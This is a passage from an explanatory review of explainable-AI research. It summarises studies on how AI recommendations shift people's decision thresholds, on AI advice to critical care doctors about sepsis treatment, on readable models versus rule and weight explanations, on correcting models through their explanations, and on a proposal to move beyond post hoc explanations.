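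In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for effects that accuracy scores would miss. They asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

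What changed was how much evidence people needed before they accepted a theme. The researchers measured this threshold as:

c = −½ × ( Z(H) + Z(F) )

H is the share of real themes that someone accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 16% of false ones has a threshold of about 0.5, while someone who accepts 69% and 31% has a threshold of 0. Both are equally good at telling real themes from false ones, but the second person accepts more false themes and misses fewer real ones.

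People who got a recommendation had a threshold 0.19 lower than people who had no AI, and those who also got an explanation had one 0.34 lower than people who had no AI. In the group that explored evidence without a recommendation, the threshold was 0.09 lower, which was not significant. In a criminal investigation, a lower threshold could mean more false accusations. But the baseline in the analysis was 1.16, far on the cautious side of 0, so the recommendations may have moved people towards a more balanced standard. Benk and Miller also report that experts are just as susceptible, but their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle.

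Experts may use a single recommendation better than Miller expects. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care doctors in the US up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose a treatment that an expert panel considered optimal in 56.3% of decisions when the AI recommended one treatment, 47.9% when it gave two or three options to consider, 42.9% when it gave one to three options to avoid, and 47.1% when they had no AI. Only the difference between the recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant.

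Doctors who always followed the recommendations would have chosen well only 31.8% of the time. Doctors who saw a recommendation chose that exact treatment more often than unaided doctors did, whether it was good or bad. But when it was bad, many chose a neighbouring treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and this was often a good choice. One doctor reported thinking longer because it felt as if someone was watching. Some doctors who saw several options found the conflicting advice frustrating.

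This experiment casts doubt on the assumption that a recommendation stops experts from thinking for themselves. It doesn't refute evaluative AI, because the less directive advice it tested didn't list the evidence for and against each option. None of these experiments tested Miller's full proposal on its intended users, who make important decisions, have time to explore and are accountable for the result.

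### Models simple enough to read

Miller recounts a different remedy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed in 2019. She argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should avoid unreadable models and use ones with a few inputs that combine in simple ways. People then don't need a second method to guess at how the model reached its decision. A simple model can also be as accurate as a complex one, at least for some data in tables. Kornowicz tried more complex algorithms for predicting income and found no significant improvement over logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability.

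But people who can read a model don't necessarily catch its mistakes. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments on apartment prices in which people could predict the output of a simple, visible model better than that of a hidden one. However, seeing a model's workings made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. The data scientists who accepted the odd spike at age 38 were also looking at charts of the model's behaviour, and some had a readable model. Miller adds that a readable model leaves people to work out how their options compare themselves.

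Designers must also decide what form the readable model should take. The loan formula is a set of weights, but a model could instead be a set of rules, such as "if savings are below 8,000 euros and income is below 45,000, refuse". *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), by the team behind CoAX, compared the two forms. Its 340 participants saw weights, rules or both. They tried to predict what a neural network would decide about wines or mushrooms, and to find one change that would reverse its decision.

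Weights helped most with wine, where the inputs had fairly steady effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were less regular. Rules worked better when people could look at them than when they had to remember them. Finding a change that would reverse the decision was harder than predicting the decision, because people had to reason backwards.

The researchers then built CoXAM, a computer model that simulates these readers. It chooses among several reasoning strategies by weighing the chance of a correct answer against the time each takes. CoXAM matched people's answers better than standard machine learning models did and reproduced most of the main findings. Designers could use such a simulation to discard confusing formats before testing the rest on people.

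These results are about how people read weights and rules, and don't settle whether Rudin is right. The weights and rules in the experiment were approximations of a neural network, so they could be easy to read and still describe the network inaccurately. A bank that made its decisions with the rules themselves would not have that problem.

### Correcting a model through its explanations

In explanatory interactive learning, a person sees a model's prediction and its explanation, then marks what is wrong with the explanation. The system uses the correction to retrain the model. For example, a radiologist could tell a model to ignore a label in the corner of an X-ray.

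Earlier research suggested that first impressions might spoil these corrections. In a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system succeed early relied on it too much, while those who saw it fail early underestimated it. Participants in that experiment had no way to correct the system. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested the effect with 713 people who could correct it.

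Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked what had led a model to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. In the first experiment, the box was right for 24 of 40 images. For one group its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, for another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The order slightly affected how much people agreed with the model. In the second experiment, people completed two sessions and believed the model had been updated in between. The order of the sessions had no significant effect on agreement. The order had small, inconsistent effects on the quality of the corrections in both experiments.

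This is reassuring for tasks in which people can easily recognise the right answer, as most can with a face. Correcting a heat map of a lung is harder, because a map that covers the diseased area looks correct even if the model is using the chest drain. The face detector was also fictitious, so the experiment can't show whether the corrections would have improved a real model.

### A call to replace explainable AI

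Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, think that improving explanations is the wrong goal. The nearly 50 authors include Brian Lim, who worked on the comparison of rules and weights, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, who had earlier criticised explanations of individual medical decisions. They propose four other aims:

- *Interactive AI*: experts test and certify how well systems perform.
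- *AI epistemology*: researchers develop firmer scientific foundations for the field.
- *User-sensible AI*: designers adapt systems to particular communities, with help from experts.
- *Model-centred interpretability*: specialists study how models work internally, without treating the results as explanations of the outside world.

Their central argument is that using a second model to explain an unreadable one post hoc creates a dilemma. If people could understand the second model and it matched the first completely, the first would no longer be unreadable. If it doesn't match completely, it is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is.

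Critics could reply, in line with Jacovi and Goldberg, that an explanation doesn't have to match the whole model to be useful. A refused applicant may need a correct answer to only one question, such as whether income counted, and an examiner can check that answer directly.

The argument is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Afroogh and colleagues limit it to post hoc explanations meant mainly to build users' trust. They leave out readable models and accept that explanation tools can help developers find faults. Critics could agree that building trust is a poor aim and still want explanations for people with good reason to distrust a decision. Miller declares explainable AI dead but still considers evaluative AI a form of it, because existing explanation tools would supply much of the evidence.
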